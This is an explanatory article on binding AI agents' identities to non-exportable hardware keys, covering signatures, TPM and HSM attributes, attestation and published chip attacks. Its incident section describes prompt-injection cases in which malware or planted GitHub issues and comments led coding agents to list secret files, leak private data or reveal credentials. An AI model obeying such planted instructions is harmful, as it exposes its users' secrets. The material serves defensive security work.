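# Hardware-bound, non-exportable keys for AI agent identity and non-repudiation

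## The proposal and the cryptography behind it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act on outside services, for instance to place an order or publish code. Hardware-bound identity is a proposal for tying these actions to the agent that took them. A security chip creates a secret number for the agent, called a signing key, and uses it to produce digital signatures on request. The chip never releases the key, so even the company that wrote the agent cannot copy it. Supporters hope that the signatures will show which running copy of an agent acted, and that nobody will be able to credibly deny the action later, a property security engineers call non-repudiation.

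In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker buys its materials through an AI agent that a software firm wrote and deploys. The agent sends a timber merchant a digitally signed order for $40,000 of oak. The merchant checks the signature, finds it valid and delivers the oak. When the invoice arrives, the furniture maker replies that its agent never placed the order.

In this example, the software firm is the agent's developer, the furniture maker is its operator (the party on whose behalf the agent runs), and the merchant is the relying party (the one who checks a signature and acts on it). The furniture maker could claim that a thief copied the key, that a second copy of the agent, left running after a test, signed the order, or that an engineer at the software firm signed it. It could also accept that the agent signed, but say that a web page had tricked it into buying unwanted oak. If the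 dispute reaches a court a year later, the machine may be gone, and the merchant will have to argue from whatever files it kept. The merchant needs the hardware to rule out these explanations, and whether the hardware can do so depends on the cryptography and on what the chips actually do.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature scheme gives the signer two keys, a private key that stays secret and is used to sign, and a public key that anyone can have. In outline, the widely used scheme EdDSA computes the public key from the private key using an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. The private key is a large random number x, and the public key is P = xG, the sum of x copies of a fixed, public point G on the curve. A computer can calculate P from x almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover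 x from P on an ordinary computer.

To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh secret number k and computes R = kG. It then hashes R, P and m together into a number e. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if any part of the data changes. Finally, the signer computes s = k + ex, and the signature is the pair (R, s). The checker knows P, m, R and s, so it can recompute e and test whether sG = R + eP. The two sides are equal because sG = kG + exG. If someone alters the order from $40,000 to $4,000, e changes and the test fails. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve s = k + ex for x, so hardware that protects x must protect every k just as closely.

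The test for a valid signature uses only public values, so the merchant or a judge can check one without being able to create one. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government standard, therefore describes a signature as evidence that the recipient can show to a third party.

A shared secret gives no such evidence. Suppose the furniture maker and the merchant had agreed on a secret K instead. The agent could attach to each order a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed from K and the order, and the merchant would check the tag by computing it again. The tag protects both of them against outsiders, but it cannot settle a dispute between them, because the merchant also holds K and could have written both the order and the tag. NIST therefore credits MACs with authenticity and integrity but not with non-repudiation. BSI's banking standard for MACs, *Financial services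 requirements for message authentication using symmetric techniques*, excludes protection against internal fraud from its scope.

Passwords and API keys are even worse. They are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds a copy, and the user typically sends the secret itself with each request. A log entry with a valid API key is evidence only that somebody had the key at that time.

A public key does not identify its owner, so the merchant relies on a certificate to connect P with the furniture maker's agent. The certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that P belongs to a named party until a given date. The merchant has to trust the authority's own public key, which usually comes with the merchant's software. The authority can revoke the certificate if something goes wrong. The certificate is not evidence of who used the private key x on a particular day, because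 a thief with a copy of x can produce signatures indistinguishable from the owner's.

Anyone who records a signed message can send it again, so a signature alone doesn't show that the sender can use the key now. To test this, the merchant's server can send a challenge, a random number it has never sent before, and the agent's side signs it and returns the signature. Passkeys, which many websites offer in place of passwords, use this exchange with a separate key pair for each site. A passkey needs a human gesture at every use, which a program running unattended cannot supply, so Ganesan (2026) proposes an equivalent for agents in *Agent Authenticator*.

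A signed challenge proves only that the signer controlled the key at the moment of login. If the merchant then lets the agent order under an ordinary session token, the merchant has a signature on the random number used as the challenge, but not on the order. The agent has to sign the order itself to give the merchant evidence about it.

### Four kinds of trusted hardware

All of this assumes that only one party can use x. If x is stored in a file, any program with permission to read the file can copy x without changing the original. Trusted hardware is the general term for devices that store x more securely, and the common kinds differ in whom they protect it from.

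A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip on a computer's motherboard, or a firmware equivalent inside the main processor. It creates keys, signs with them on command and records what the computer has booted. The TPM isolates the key from the operating system and every program running on it, so even malware with full administrator rights should be unable to read it. But the agent's code and the text it works on stay in ordinary memory, where an administrator can read or alter them, and any program with permission to send commands to the TPM can use it to sign.

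A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device for storing and using keys, usually a plug-in card or a box on the network. Certificate authorities and payment companies rely on them. An HSM isolates its keys from the servers that send it work and protects them from people with physical access to the device. Depending on the model, tampering leaves visible marks, raises an alarm or triggers deletion of the keys. Laboratories test HSMs against FIPS 140, a US standard with four levels, and most certified models reach level 3. An HSM offers less protection against its own administrators, who decide which servers may request signatures. Many HSMs can also export encrypted backups of their keys.

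A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip found in bank cards and hardware security keys. Phones and laptops have similar components, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor within the main chip, and StrongBox on Android. These isolate keys from the device's main operating system and apps, and from anyone who steals the device. The owner usually unlocks the key with a PIN or a fingerprint. A purchasing agent that places orders overnight may have nobody there to do this, so its software must have standing permission to use the key.

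A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that keeps its code and memory out of reach of the machine's administrator. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do this for a whole virtual machine, so the cloud company that owns the server should not be able to see inside it. AWS Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's own hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines), which keeps out the customer's administrators but still requires trusting Amazon. A TEE can hold the agent's software as well as its key, so Ganesan ranks it above TPMs and phone chips, which leave the surrounding software exposed. It may not hold the whole agent, however, because many agents call a language model over the internet, and the model's computation then happens elsewhere.

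### Remote attestation

The merchant receives only a public key and signatures, which look the same whether the private key x is stored in a TEE or in a text file. Remote attestation adds a statement, signed by the hardware, about what software is running or how the hardware holds a key. The process has four steps: measure, sign, verify and decide.

Measuring software means hashing it before it runs, and the resulting hash is called a measurement. A TPM combines many measurements in a register. For each new component, it replaces the register's current value r with the hash of r and the component's measurement together. The final value depends on every component and on their order, and software that starts later cannot restore an earlier value without a restart. A TEE typically measures the contents of its protected memory at launch.

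The party that wants assurance then sends a challenge, and the hardware returns the measurement and the challenge, signed with an attestation key. This key is separate from the agent's signing key and has a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. For the oak order, the signed statement also has to include the agent's public key P. Otherwise, the merchant learns only that a genuine machine somewhere is running the right software, not where x is.

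A verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a list of expected values. It can get these values by compiling the agent's source code and hashing the result, if the developer has published the code and the build is repeatable, or it can trust values supplied by the developer.

Last, the relying party decides what to do with the answer. The merchant might accept small orders under any key and require a TEE above $10,000. Ganesan's example is a rule that anyone publishing a software package needs a key in dedicated hardware and a human's approval. The internet standard for attestation separates the machine that produces the evidence from the verifier that appraises it, so a merchant who doesn't know AMD's certificate formats can leave the appraisal to a specialist.

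Everyone in this process trusts the manufacturer's attestation key. A measurement usually covers software as it was at launch, so it does not change when an agent later reads web pages. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about the certificates that cloud systems issue to running processes after checking them. Such a certificate authenticates the container but does not guarantee what the process in it will do next.

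### Why agents raise the problem now

Few of these precautions are in place for agents today. According to Ganesan, a coding agent inherits whatever credentials are in the programmer's environment, such as an SSH key, a GitHub access token, a cloud login, or a token for publishing to npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages). Anyone who copies these credentials can use them. Programmers have accepted this risk for years, but agents increase it. An agent reads text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. It also starts subprocesses that are not covered by its own safeguards, and it acts faster than anyone can check.

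Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard connector that Anthropic released in November 2024. Each tool sits behind a small program called an MCP server. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reported that most MCP servers, including the official ones for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab, take their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often by way of a configuration file. By default, a program passes its environment variables to every program it starts, so a secret stored there reaches each subprocess without anyone stealing it.

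Ganesan collects several measurements of how common this is, but the original sources support them a little less firmly than his summary suggests. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, a standard by which a service issues limited, usually short-lived tokens. The analysis comes from Skverer (2025), *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, published by Astrix, a company that sells credential management. Skverer's team had a language model classify the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and did not examine the code. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to be real servers, so the percentages probably rest on fewer than 4,000. Skverer also doubts the 88% figure, because the model was likely to misjudge whether a server needed credentials, and the model could not identify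 the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Static secrets would still be more common than OAuth even if the model had misclassified many servers, since they outnumbered it by about six to one where the model could identify the type.

The leak figures come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), and GitGuardian too sells a remedy, scanning for leaked secrets. It counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% on the year. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the rate per commit fell slightly. Leaks of secrets for AI services grew faster than commits, rising 81% to about 1.28 million. MCP configuration files held 24,008 distinct secrets, of which 2,117 still worked. Revocation is also slow. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026.

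Ganesan's paper also tabulates five incidents from 2025 and 2026, two of which were real, large-scale thefts. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, which searched each victim's machine for credentials and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) reports 2,349 distinct secrets, about half still valid when GitGuardian checked. Ganesan puts the number of affected machines at 1,079. GitGuardian's summary has the same figure, but its detailed account uses 1,079 for repositories that contained at least one secret. The two totals are probably close, since the malware uploaded each set of stolen data to a separate repository.

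The Nx malware also prompted AI command-line agents installed on victims' machines to list files that might hold secrets. Only 95 inventories appeared from the 366 targeted systems, and some models refused the request. The stolen tokens caused more damage. About a day later, the attackers used them to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. The attackers could do this through GitHub's interface with a copy of the token, without access to the victims' machines.

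The other large theft came from Shai-Hulud, a worm that has returned in several waves. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes the wave of August 2026, which hit more than 400 npm packages, a count that Microsoft confirms. The worm collected credentials for Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, among many others. When it found an npm token that could publish without a second authentication factor, it published infected versions of every package the victim controlled. The worm's commits carried the author name "claude". This bears directly on the furniture maker's dispute, because the author field of a commit is free text, and a reader of the project's history would have seen an AI agent named as the author of work that malware did.

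The remaining entries show that the attacks work, but they don't measure how often anyone carries them out. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports a demonstration in which researchers planted a malicious issue in their own public repository and got an agent to copy private data, including a salary, into a public pull request. In "Comment and Control", which SecurityWeek covered, researchers used crafted GitHub comments and titles to make coding agents from several vendors reveal credentials. Ganesan's last entry gathers further exploits of coding agents from press coverage. The Invariant demonstration also differs from the thefts because no credential leaked. The agent used its own token, from its own machine, to follow a stranger's instructions. Ganesan's remedy for that case is a mandate, a statement signed by a human that limits what the agent's key may be used for. The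 hardware plays little part in this remedy.

Current practice makes it hard to tell who acted, even when there is no attacker. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. If six agents and two employees use one key, the merchant cannot tell from its log which of them acted. The agent's software cannot identify the agent by itself either, because anyone with a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) can run many identical copies at once.

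### The argument in five premises

A key that stays in hardware looks like an answer to much of this, and the case for it is easier to examine as an explicit argument. Applied to the oak order, it has five premises:

1. The signing key exists only in the hardware. No thief has a copy of x.
2. Only one agent instance can use the key, an instance being one running copy of an agent with its own memory and history. The forgotten test copy could not have signed.
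3. The developer cannot use the key. No engineer at the software firm could have signed in the agent's place.
4. What the key signs is what the agent was authorised to do. The $40,000 order fell within the furniture maker's instructions, and nobody had tricked the agent into placing it.
5. A third party can establish all of this later. A judge who has never seen the machine can check each of the other premises from evidence that survives.

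The conclusion is that the furniture maker cannot credibly deny the order, meaning that an informed outsider would not believe its denial. This conclusion depends on every premise. Even if the chip is flawless, the furniture maker could still blame the software firm if an engineer there could have used the chip to sign the order. Proof that the agent itself signed also does not establish that it was authorized to buy oak.

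## What it means for a key to be non-exportable

Premise 1 holds only if no copy of the signing key x exists outside the agent's hardware. Manufacturers usually promise this by calling a key "non-exportable", but the word can refer to any of four properties:

- Local generation: the device created x itself, so x has never existed anywhere else.
- Unreadability: the device never outputs x in readable form.
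- Non-transferability: the device will not move x to another device, even in encrypted form.
- Conditional use: the device signs with x only under stated conditions, such as a correct PIN or an approved operating system.

A device can provide some of these properties without the others. If an engineer makes a key on a laptop and loads it into a smart card, the card may never reveal the key, but the laptop may still have a copy. An HSM that sends an encrypted copy of x to a backup device has transferred x without making it readable. A chip that generated x and will never release it may still sign for any program that sends it a request. Premise 1 requires local generation, unreadability and non-transferability. Conditional use matters more to the later premises about who used the key and with what authority.

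*Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) makes a similar division. It defines a "non-exfiltratable" key as one that hardware generates and uses but never releases, and it treats the conditions of use separately. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. The IETF has not adopted it.

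### Key attributes in HSMs and TPMs

Most HSMs and smart cards share a programming interface called PKCS#11. The standards body OASIS maintains it, and version 3.2 dates from November 2025. A program that uses the interface gets a handle, a number that refers to the private key x during one session. The device returns only signatures, so the program never receives x.

Each key has true-or-false attributes, four of which concern its export and origin. If "sensitive" is true, the device will not output x in plaintext. If "extractable" is false, the device will not output x even in encrypted form (called wrapping). "Never-extractable" records whether "extractable" has been false for the key's whole life, and "local" records whether the device generated the key.

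OASIS's current error codes include one for trying to read a protected key and another for trying to wrap an unextractable key. A key can therefore be both sensitive and extractable. Such a key leaves the device only in encrypted form, but anyone who has the wrapping key can decrypt it and use the copy.

In version 2.11 of *Private Key Objects*, the standard's chapter on private keys, the owner can change "sensitive" only to true and "extractable" only to false. A key can still become unextractable after somebody has copied it. The "never-extractable" attribute records whether a key has ever been extractable. The caller cannot falsify it, because the footnotes in *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard* forbid setting it when creating, generating or importing a key. According to *Key Attribute Defaults*, part of the manual from the HSM maker Thales, the attribute also covers any keys from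 which the device derived this one. That is necessary because anyone with a copy of the original key could repeat the derivation.

PKCS#11 can express some conditions too. Version 2.20 of *Private Key Objects* includes one attribute that restricts wrapping to trusted wrapping keys and another that requires the user to authenticate for every use of the key. PKCS#11 is weaker on non-transferability. Setting "extractable" to false blocks the interface's own wrapping command, but some HSMs have separate, manufacturer-specific commands for copying such keys to other devices in a cluster.

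TPMs handle transfer more explicitly. A TPM has little memory, so it keeps most keys on the computer's disk, each encrypted under a parent key. The parent may have a parent of its own, and the chain ends at a key that the chip derives from an internal secret. The encrypted file does leave the chip, but it is useless without the parent. The Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM 2.0 specification, defines three attributes that matter here:

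- fixedParent: nobody can re-encrypt the key under a different parent.
- fixedTPM: neither the key nor anything above it in the chain can move to another TPM.
- sensitiveDataOrigin: the TPM generated the secret part of the key.

A key with fixedParent but without fixedTPM can move to another chip only along with its parent, so non-transferability depends on fixedTPM. A TPM key can also have a policy, for instance that the chip will sign only while its boot registers have certain values. The key's name is the hash of its public description, which includes the attributes and the policy, so changing an attribute later produces a key with a different name.

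### Why an imported key is weaker

A device can report only what has happened to a key since the key arrived. Suppose the software firm generates x on an engineer's laptop, imports it into an HSM, and sets "sensitive" to true and "extractable" to false. The HSM then protects x as well as it protects any other key, but if the laptop's nightly backup includes x, a thief who finds the backup can sign oak orders without access to the HSM.

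The merchant can detect the import by checking the "local" or "never-extractable" attribute, because PKCS#11 sets both to false for an imported key. Checking only "sensitive" and "extractable" would not reveal the import, because their values are the same as for a key that the HSM generated.

A careful checker requires a TPM key to have sensitiveDataOrigin, fixedTPM and fixedParent all on. Checking sensitiveDataOrigin alone is not enough, because someone could create a key in software, mark it as generated by a TPM, and then import it. TPMs accept imported keys only if fixedTPM and fixedParent are both off.

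Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, built a PKCS#11 signing system for agents at Huawei. Their system can import existing keys as non-extractable, but they too claim the strongest guarantee only for keys that the device generated. Importing a key lets a firm keep its existing public key and certificates, but it is a poor choice when signatures must serve as evidence, because the firm would have to prove that it destroyed every earlier copy of the key and has no practical way to do so.

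### How a distant party checks the attributes

The merchant can't rely on a key's attributes if the only evidence for them is the furniture maker's word. Sambrook and Sovio developed their system on SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM, then switched to a real TPM by changing one line of configuration and none of their code. Software can evidently imitate the whole interface, including favourable attribute values, so the merchant needs a signature from a genuine chip.

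With a TPM, a certificate authority usually does the checking on the merchant's behalf, in four steps.

Each TPM has an endorsement key, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate stating that this key belongs to a genuine TPM. The authority first follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root. The endorsement key is normally used to decrypt, not to sign, partly for privacy, since its signatures would let every service recognise the same machine. The TPM therefore creates a separate attestation key for signing statements, and the authority must confirm that both keys are in the same TPM.

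Credential activation lets an authority check that an attestation key is in the same TPM as an endorsement key. The machine sends the public description of its attestation key, and the authority hashes it to get the key's name, A. The authority then picks a random secret c and a random seed. It encrypts c with a key computed from the seed and A, and encrypts the seed to the endorsement key. Only the genuine TPM can decrypt the seed. To recover c, the TPM must also combine the seed with the name of an attestation key it has loaded, and any name other than A gives the wrong result. When the machine returns c, the authority knows that the TPM has both keys. Since A covers the attestation key's attributes, the authority can check that this key also cannot leave the chip.

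In the next step, key certification, the TPM generates the agent's signing key x and uses the attestation key to sign a statement containing the new key's name. The machine sends the authority this statement and the new key's full public description, which includes the public key P and the attributes fixedTPM, fixedParent and sensitiveDataOrigin. The authority hashes the description and compares the result with the name in the signed statement. The machine cannot forge such a statement by having the TPM sign made-up text with the attestation key, because the TPM restricts this key and will not use it to sign outside data that imitates the TPM's own format.

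The last requirement is a fresh nonce, a random challenge from the authority that the TPM includes in the signed statement. A key's TPM attributes never change, so an old statement about them remains correct even after the machine has been scrapped. The nonce shows that the TPM has the key loaded now, which prevents someone from replaying an old statement.

If every check succeeds, the authority can issue a certificate for P, and the merchant can rely on it without knowing anything about TPMs. The checks show the authority that a genuine chip generated x and will not release it, as long as the manufacturer's certificates are sound and nobody has broken the chip. They don't show where the chip is, so a TPM in the software firm's office would pass the same checks as one in the furniture maker's server.

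### A common format for HSM evidence

HSM makers have their own attestation formats, so a certificate authority that accepts several brands needs software for each. *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format. An HSM would sign a list of claims about the device (such as its model, firmware version and debugging state), the keys, and the request, including the verifier's nonce. The key claims include "extractable", "sensitive", "never-extractable" and "local", with their PKCS#11 meanings. Fiset and colleagues expect TPMs to keep using their own protocols.

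The proposal leaves some important decisions to the verifier. Software called the presenter asks the HSM for evidence and chooses which claims to request. It cannot change the returned claims without breaking the signature, but it can avoid requesting ones that might be unfavorable. A merchant's verifier should therefore reject evidence that lacks "local" or "never-extractable". The nonce is optional, because a very simple device might have only a fixed statement from the factory. The verifier also has to look up the HSM's FIPS certificate separately, because a claim that the HSM runs in a mode consistent with FIPS level 3 does not mean that a laboratory certified it at that level.

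The verifier must also check who certified the HSM's attestation key. Usually the manufacturer does this, but the proposal lets the operator replace the manufacturer's certificate with its own when installing the HSM. This is reasonable for a company auditing its own equipment, but in the oak dispute, the merchant's evidence about the furniture maker's HSM would depend on a certificate issued by the furniture maker.

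None of the eight standard key claims deals with copying between clustered HSMs. Fiset and colleagues describe a case in which a key marked non-exportable migrates to another HSM, and the receiving device checks how the previous one protected it. A manufacturer could define an extra claim to report whether a key has moved, but a verifier would have to know about that claim to use it.

The IETF's working group on remote attestation has adopted this proposal and intends it to become a standard, so it has more backing than an individual draft. At the group's meeting in Shenzhen, Birkholz, Fiset and colleagues reported 34 closed and 10 opened issues in slides also titled *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*. The version that Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues (2026) submitted in March had not reached the IETF's steering group, which approves standards. Version 07, from July 2026, is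 still a work in progress and expires in January 2027 unless the group renews it.

Two related drafts date from October 2025. *Remote Attestation with CSRs* (Ounsworth, 2025) covers how to send evidence to a certificate authority with a certificate request. The other (Mihalcea, 2025) is a proposal for key attestation based on the Entity Attestation Token, a general format for evidence about devices.

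### Four assurance levels

Few merchants will want to read lists of attributes, even in a common format. In his Agent Authenticator design, Ganesan reduces the evidence to four assurance levels, AL0 to AL3, so a service can require "AL2 or better" without naming any chip. He defines each level by where the key is, and the exposures in the table follow from this.

| Level | Where the key is | What remains exposed |
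|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software, for instance a file | Any program that can read the file can copy the key and use it anywhere |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud platform's word for its identity | Malware with administrator rights can copy a software key, and a cloud identity depends on the platform's honesty and security |
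| AL2 | In dedicated hardware such as a TPM, Apple's Secure Enclave or Android's StrongBox | Malware on the host cannot copy the key, but it may get the hardware to sign, and it can alter the agent |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with the software around the agent measured | Text that the agent reads can still mislead it, and a language model running elsewhere is outside the protection |

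Moving from AL1 to AL2 strengthens premise 1 the most because the key can no longer be copied. AL3 also protects the agent's software, which matters more to the premises about who used the key.

A single number loses detail. A certified HSM and a phone's security chip both seem to fit the definition of AL2, although an HSM's administrators may be able to copy its keys to a backup. The definitions also don't cover imported keys. Ganesan's procedure generates every key in hardware, so a key created this way should have no earlier copies, but a merchant who sees only "AL2" relies on the verifier to have checked that the procedure was followed. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so there is no evidence of how reliably verifiers would assign the levels.

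Many cloud servers have a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider implements in software for each virtual machine. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues warn that a snapshot, clone or live migration of the virtual machine can carry the virtual TPM's state, including the keys. In that case fixedTPM ties the key to a virtual chip that somebody can duplicate. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues would accept a virtual TPM only if the provider ties it to one instance and prevents anyone from restoring an old state. Ganesan's AL2 lists TPM 2.0 without distinguishing virtual TPMs, so a merchant who relies on Ganesan's levels should ask whether the TPM is virtual.

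### Tokens and short-lived keys as alternatives

Hardware keys require money and effort, and other methods also limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. The baseline is the bearer token, which anyone with a copy can use.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published in 2023, ties a token to a key pair that the client creates. The server that issues the token writes a hash of the client's public key into it. With each request, the client sends the token and a short statement, signed with its private key, that contains the request type, the web address, the time and a unique number. Someone who steals only the token cannot sign new statements.

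DPoP does not require hardware. If the private key is in a file next to the token, malware can copy both. The signed statement also leaves out the body of the request, where "$40,000 of oak" would normally appear. The merchant could use the signature to show that somebody with the client's key sent a request to its order page at 2:14 a.m., but not what the request ordered. Ganesan's design fills both gaps by having a hardware key sign a description of the action before the merchant issues a short-lived DPoP token for the same key.

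Cloud companies often use short-lived software keys, a practice called workload identity. In SPIRE, a widely used open-source system, a helper on each server identifies the programs running there and obtains certificates for them, so nobody has to put a password in a configuration file. By default a certificate lasts an hour, and SPIRE replaces it and its key about halfway through. The private key is in ordinary memory, so malware can copy it, but the copy soon stops working. Ganesan complains that these systems have no place for a human approver and suit developers' laptops poorly.

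An attacker can't copy a hardware key, but one who is already on the machine may still be able to use it there. This is the main issue in a dispute over whether short-lived keys are good enough.

### Whether frequent rotation is enough

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues at WinMagic, which sells endpoint encryption and authentication, call it a compensating control, meaning it makes up for a weakness elsewhere. In their view, companies rotate software keys because thieves can copy them, a reason that disappears if the key cannot leave the hardware. They propose credentials with no fixed expiry date that work only while the hardware will sign with the key. The hardware would stop signing when a condition failed, for instance when the agent's software no longer matched its approved measurement. A grant to an agent would then end when the agent did, without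 a revocation message. A verifier could also check the credential without contacting the issuer, which suits factories and other places with poor connections.

The best argument for rotation is that hardware keys often add little protection beyond it. Suppose that certificates last an hour and SPIRE replaces them after 30 minutes. A thief who copies the current key at a random moment can use it for between 30 and 60 minutes, or 45 on average. To continue, the thief needs access to the machine to copy the next key, but a thief with that access can often make a hardware key sign too. The hardware then only stops the thief from signing for an average of 45 minutes after losing access, and many companies would reasonably decline to buy special chips for that.

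The recent thefts give this argument some support. The Nx attackers took about a day to use their stolen tokens against private repositories, and tokens that lasted an hour would have expired by then. GitGuardian found that most of the leaked secrets it confirmed in 2022 still worked years later, and rotating secrets fixes that without new hardware.

Rotation also helps with problems that non-export does not address. Each renewal lets the issuer check whether the agent should still be running and whether its permissions are still right. If a hardware flaw has exposed keys, regular replacement limits the damage even before anyone discovers the flaw. Software keys also work on machines without suitable chips. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues accept this last point and recommend short-lived software keys for programs that start and stop within milliseconds and share a server's hardware, where signing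 in hardware for every connection would be too slow.

They also concede other limits, which narrows the disagreement. A failed condition blocks the next signature but does not close a connection that is already open. If the furniture maker withdraws the agent's permission to buy oak while the software stays healthy, the hardware will keep signing, so the merchant has to learn of the withdrawal some other way. The conditions depend partly on software, and a deep enough compromise could feed that software false information. Deployments may still need to rotate identifiers and other details in the credential.

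Fast attacks weaken the case for rotation. Sambrook and Sovio cite an agent framework that lost its private keys to a malicious email in under five minutes, and 45 minutes is plenty of time for a self-spreading worm such as Shai-Hulud. Renewal can also be a weak point if the agent gets each new key by presenting a long-lived password, because a thief will steal the password instead. SPIRE reduces this risk by checking the running program, but a homemade rotation script may not.

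A more basic objection is that rotation does not provide non-repudiation. When the agent logs in, the merchant's server checks the date and rejects an expired key, but people examine a signed order later. A thief with an expired copy of x can still sign an order with last month's date on it, and the signature will verify. Unless an independent party recorded when the order existed, the furniture maker can say that somebody forged it afterwards. Even with a reliable timestamp, the furniture maker can say that somebody signed the order with a copy while the key was still valid. Rotation makes this less likely for any particular order, but the merchant cannot rule it out.

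So frequent rotation can be enough for controlling access, where a company wants to keep its expected losses low, but it is not enough for premise 1, which requires that no copy exists. The merchant can combine rotation with non-exportable keys, because hardware can also generate new keys on a schedule. In Ganesan's design, a cloud agent's key stays in hardware and lasts for a single task, while a key on a laptop lasts until its mandate expires or somebody revokes it. Rotation adds work because every new key needs its own attestation, and the merchant has to keep the evidence for each key that signed an order.

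## How keys in trusted hardware have been exposed

Attributes and certificates support premise 1 only if the chip works as its maker designed it, and researchers have found many chips that don't. Some generated keys that an outsider could calculate, and others leaked x through small differences in timing. With several, someone with cheap equipment and a few hours alone with the machine could extract the secrets. These were laboratory demonstrations, whereas the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks were real thefts of secrets held in software. The merchant most needs to know who could carry out each attack.

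### Weak key generation

A chip that never leaks its private key is still insecure if it generated the key badly. Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *ROCA* (2017) that Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, had made this mistake with RSA keys. RSA is an older signature scheme whose public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can recover the primes from the product. Infineon's library generated primes with a particular structure, which left few enough candidates to make a search practical.

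The attacker needed only the public key, not access to the device. Nemec and colleagues estimated that recovering a 2048-bit private key would take about 141 years on a single processor core and cost $20,000 to $40,000. The work is easy to split among machines, so CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) put the worst case at 17 days on 1,000 rented cloud instances. Recovering a 1024-bit key cost $40 to $80. Few thieves would spend $40,000 to forge one $40,000 oak order, but a key that signs a company's orders for a year is worth more.

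The flaw went back to at least 2012. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-15361* (2017) lists Infineon's TPM firmware and the YubiKey 4 among the affected products. Nemec and colleagues found about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number might be a hundred or even a thousand times higher. Infineon had eight months' notice before publication, and Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates. An update stops a chip from making weak keys but doesn't fix existing ones, so owners also had to replace those.

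One workaround Nemec and colleagues suggested was to generate the key in ordinary software and import it. This fixes the weakness, but the device no longer generates the key itself. The flaw did not affect elliptic-curve keys like the one in the oak example. The structure is also visible in the public key, so a certificate authority can quickly test an RSA key before certifying it.

### Timing and electromagnetic leaks

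An attacker can calculate the private key x from a single k, the fresh secret number behind each signature, or from partial knowledge of many k values. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found that some TPMs signed slightly faster when k was unusually small, so an attacker could time many signatures and pick out the fast ones. Each of these satisfies k = s − ex (in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number), where the attacker knows s and e. The true x must make all of these k values small at once, which a wrong x almost never does. Lattice reduction, a mathematical technique, finds that x efficiently.

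Moghimi and colleagues recovered a private key from Intel's firmware TPM in less than two minutes by timing about 1,300 signatures. Recovering one from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics took fewer than 40,000 signatures. An attacker would normally time the signatures from the same computer, but the researchers also recovered a VPN server's key over a local network by timing 45,000 logins. An agent that signs a challenge for anyone who asks would give outsiders a similar opportunity, although timing is much noisier over the internet. Intel issued a firmware update in November 2019, nine months after the first report. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version, which resisted the attack when the researchers tested it.

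Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found a related leak in Infineon's library, which implements ECDSA, a widely used relative of EdDSA in which the signer has to divide by k. How long this division took depended on k, and an antenna near the chip could pick up the difference. Roche recorded a YubiKey 5 for a few minutes and calculated its private key in about 24 hours, which he thinks better engineering could cut to under an hour. The attacker has to open the token's plastic case, and Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* puts the cost of the equipment at €11,000. An attacker who then repaired the case and returned the token would have a working clone without the owner's knowledge.

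This flaw affects all YubiKey 5 models with firmware older than version 5.7, which was released in May 2024. Roche found the same leak in Infineon's TPMs. According to Candid.Technology, the flaw can't be fixed in affected YubiKeys, so owners have to replace them. EdDSA avoids this leak because it does not divide by k, but the agent can use it only if its chip supports it.

Certification didn't catch any of these flaws. The chips with weak RSA keys had passed evaluations under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme. The STMicroelectronics TPM had a Common Criteria certificate whose requirements explicitly covered timing leaks. Infineon's ECDSA code went through about 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations in 14 years. A certificate shows that a laboratory looked for known weaknesses, but it doesn't prove to a merchant that the private key x has never leaked.

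### Faults in firmware TPMs

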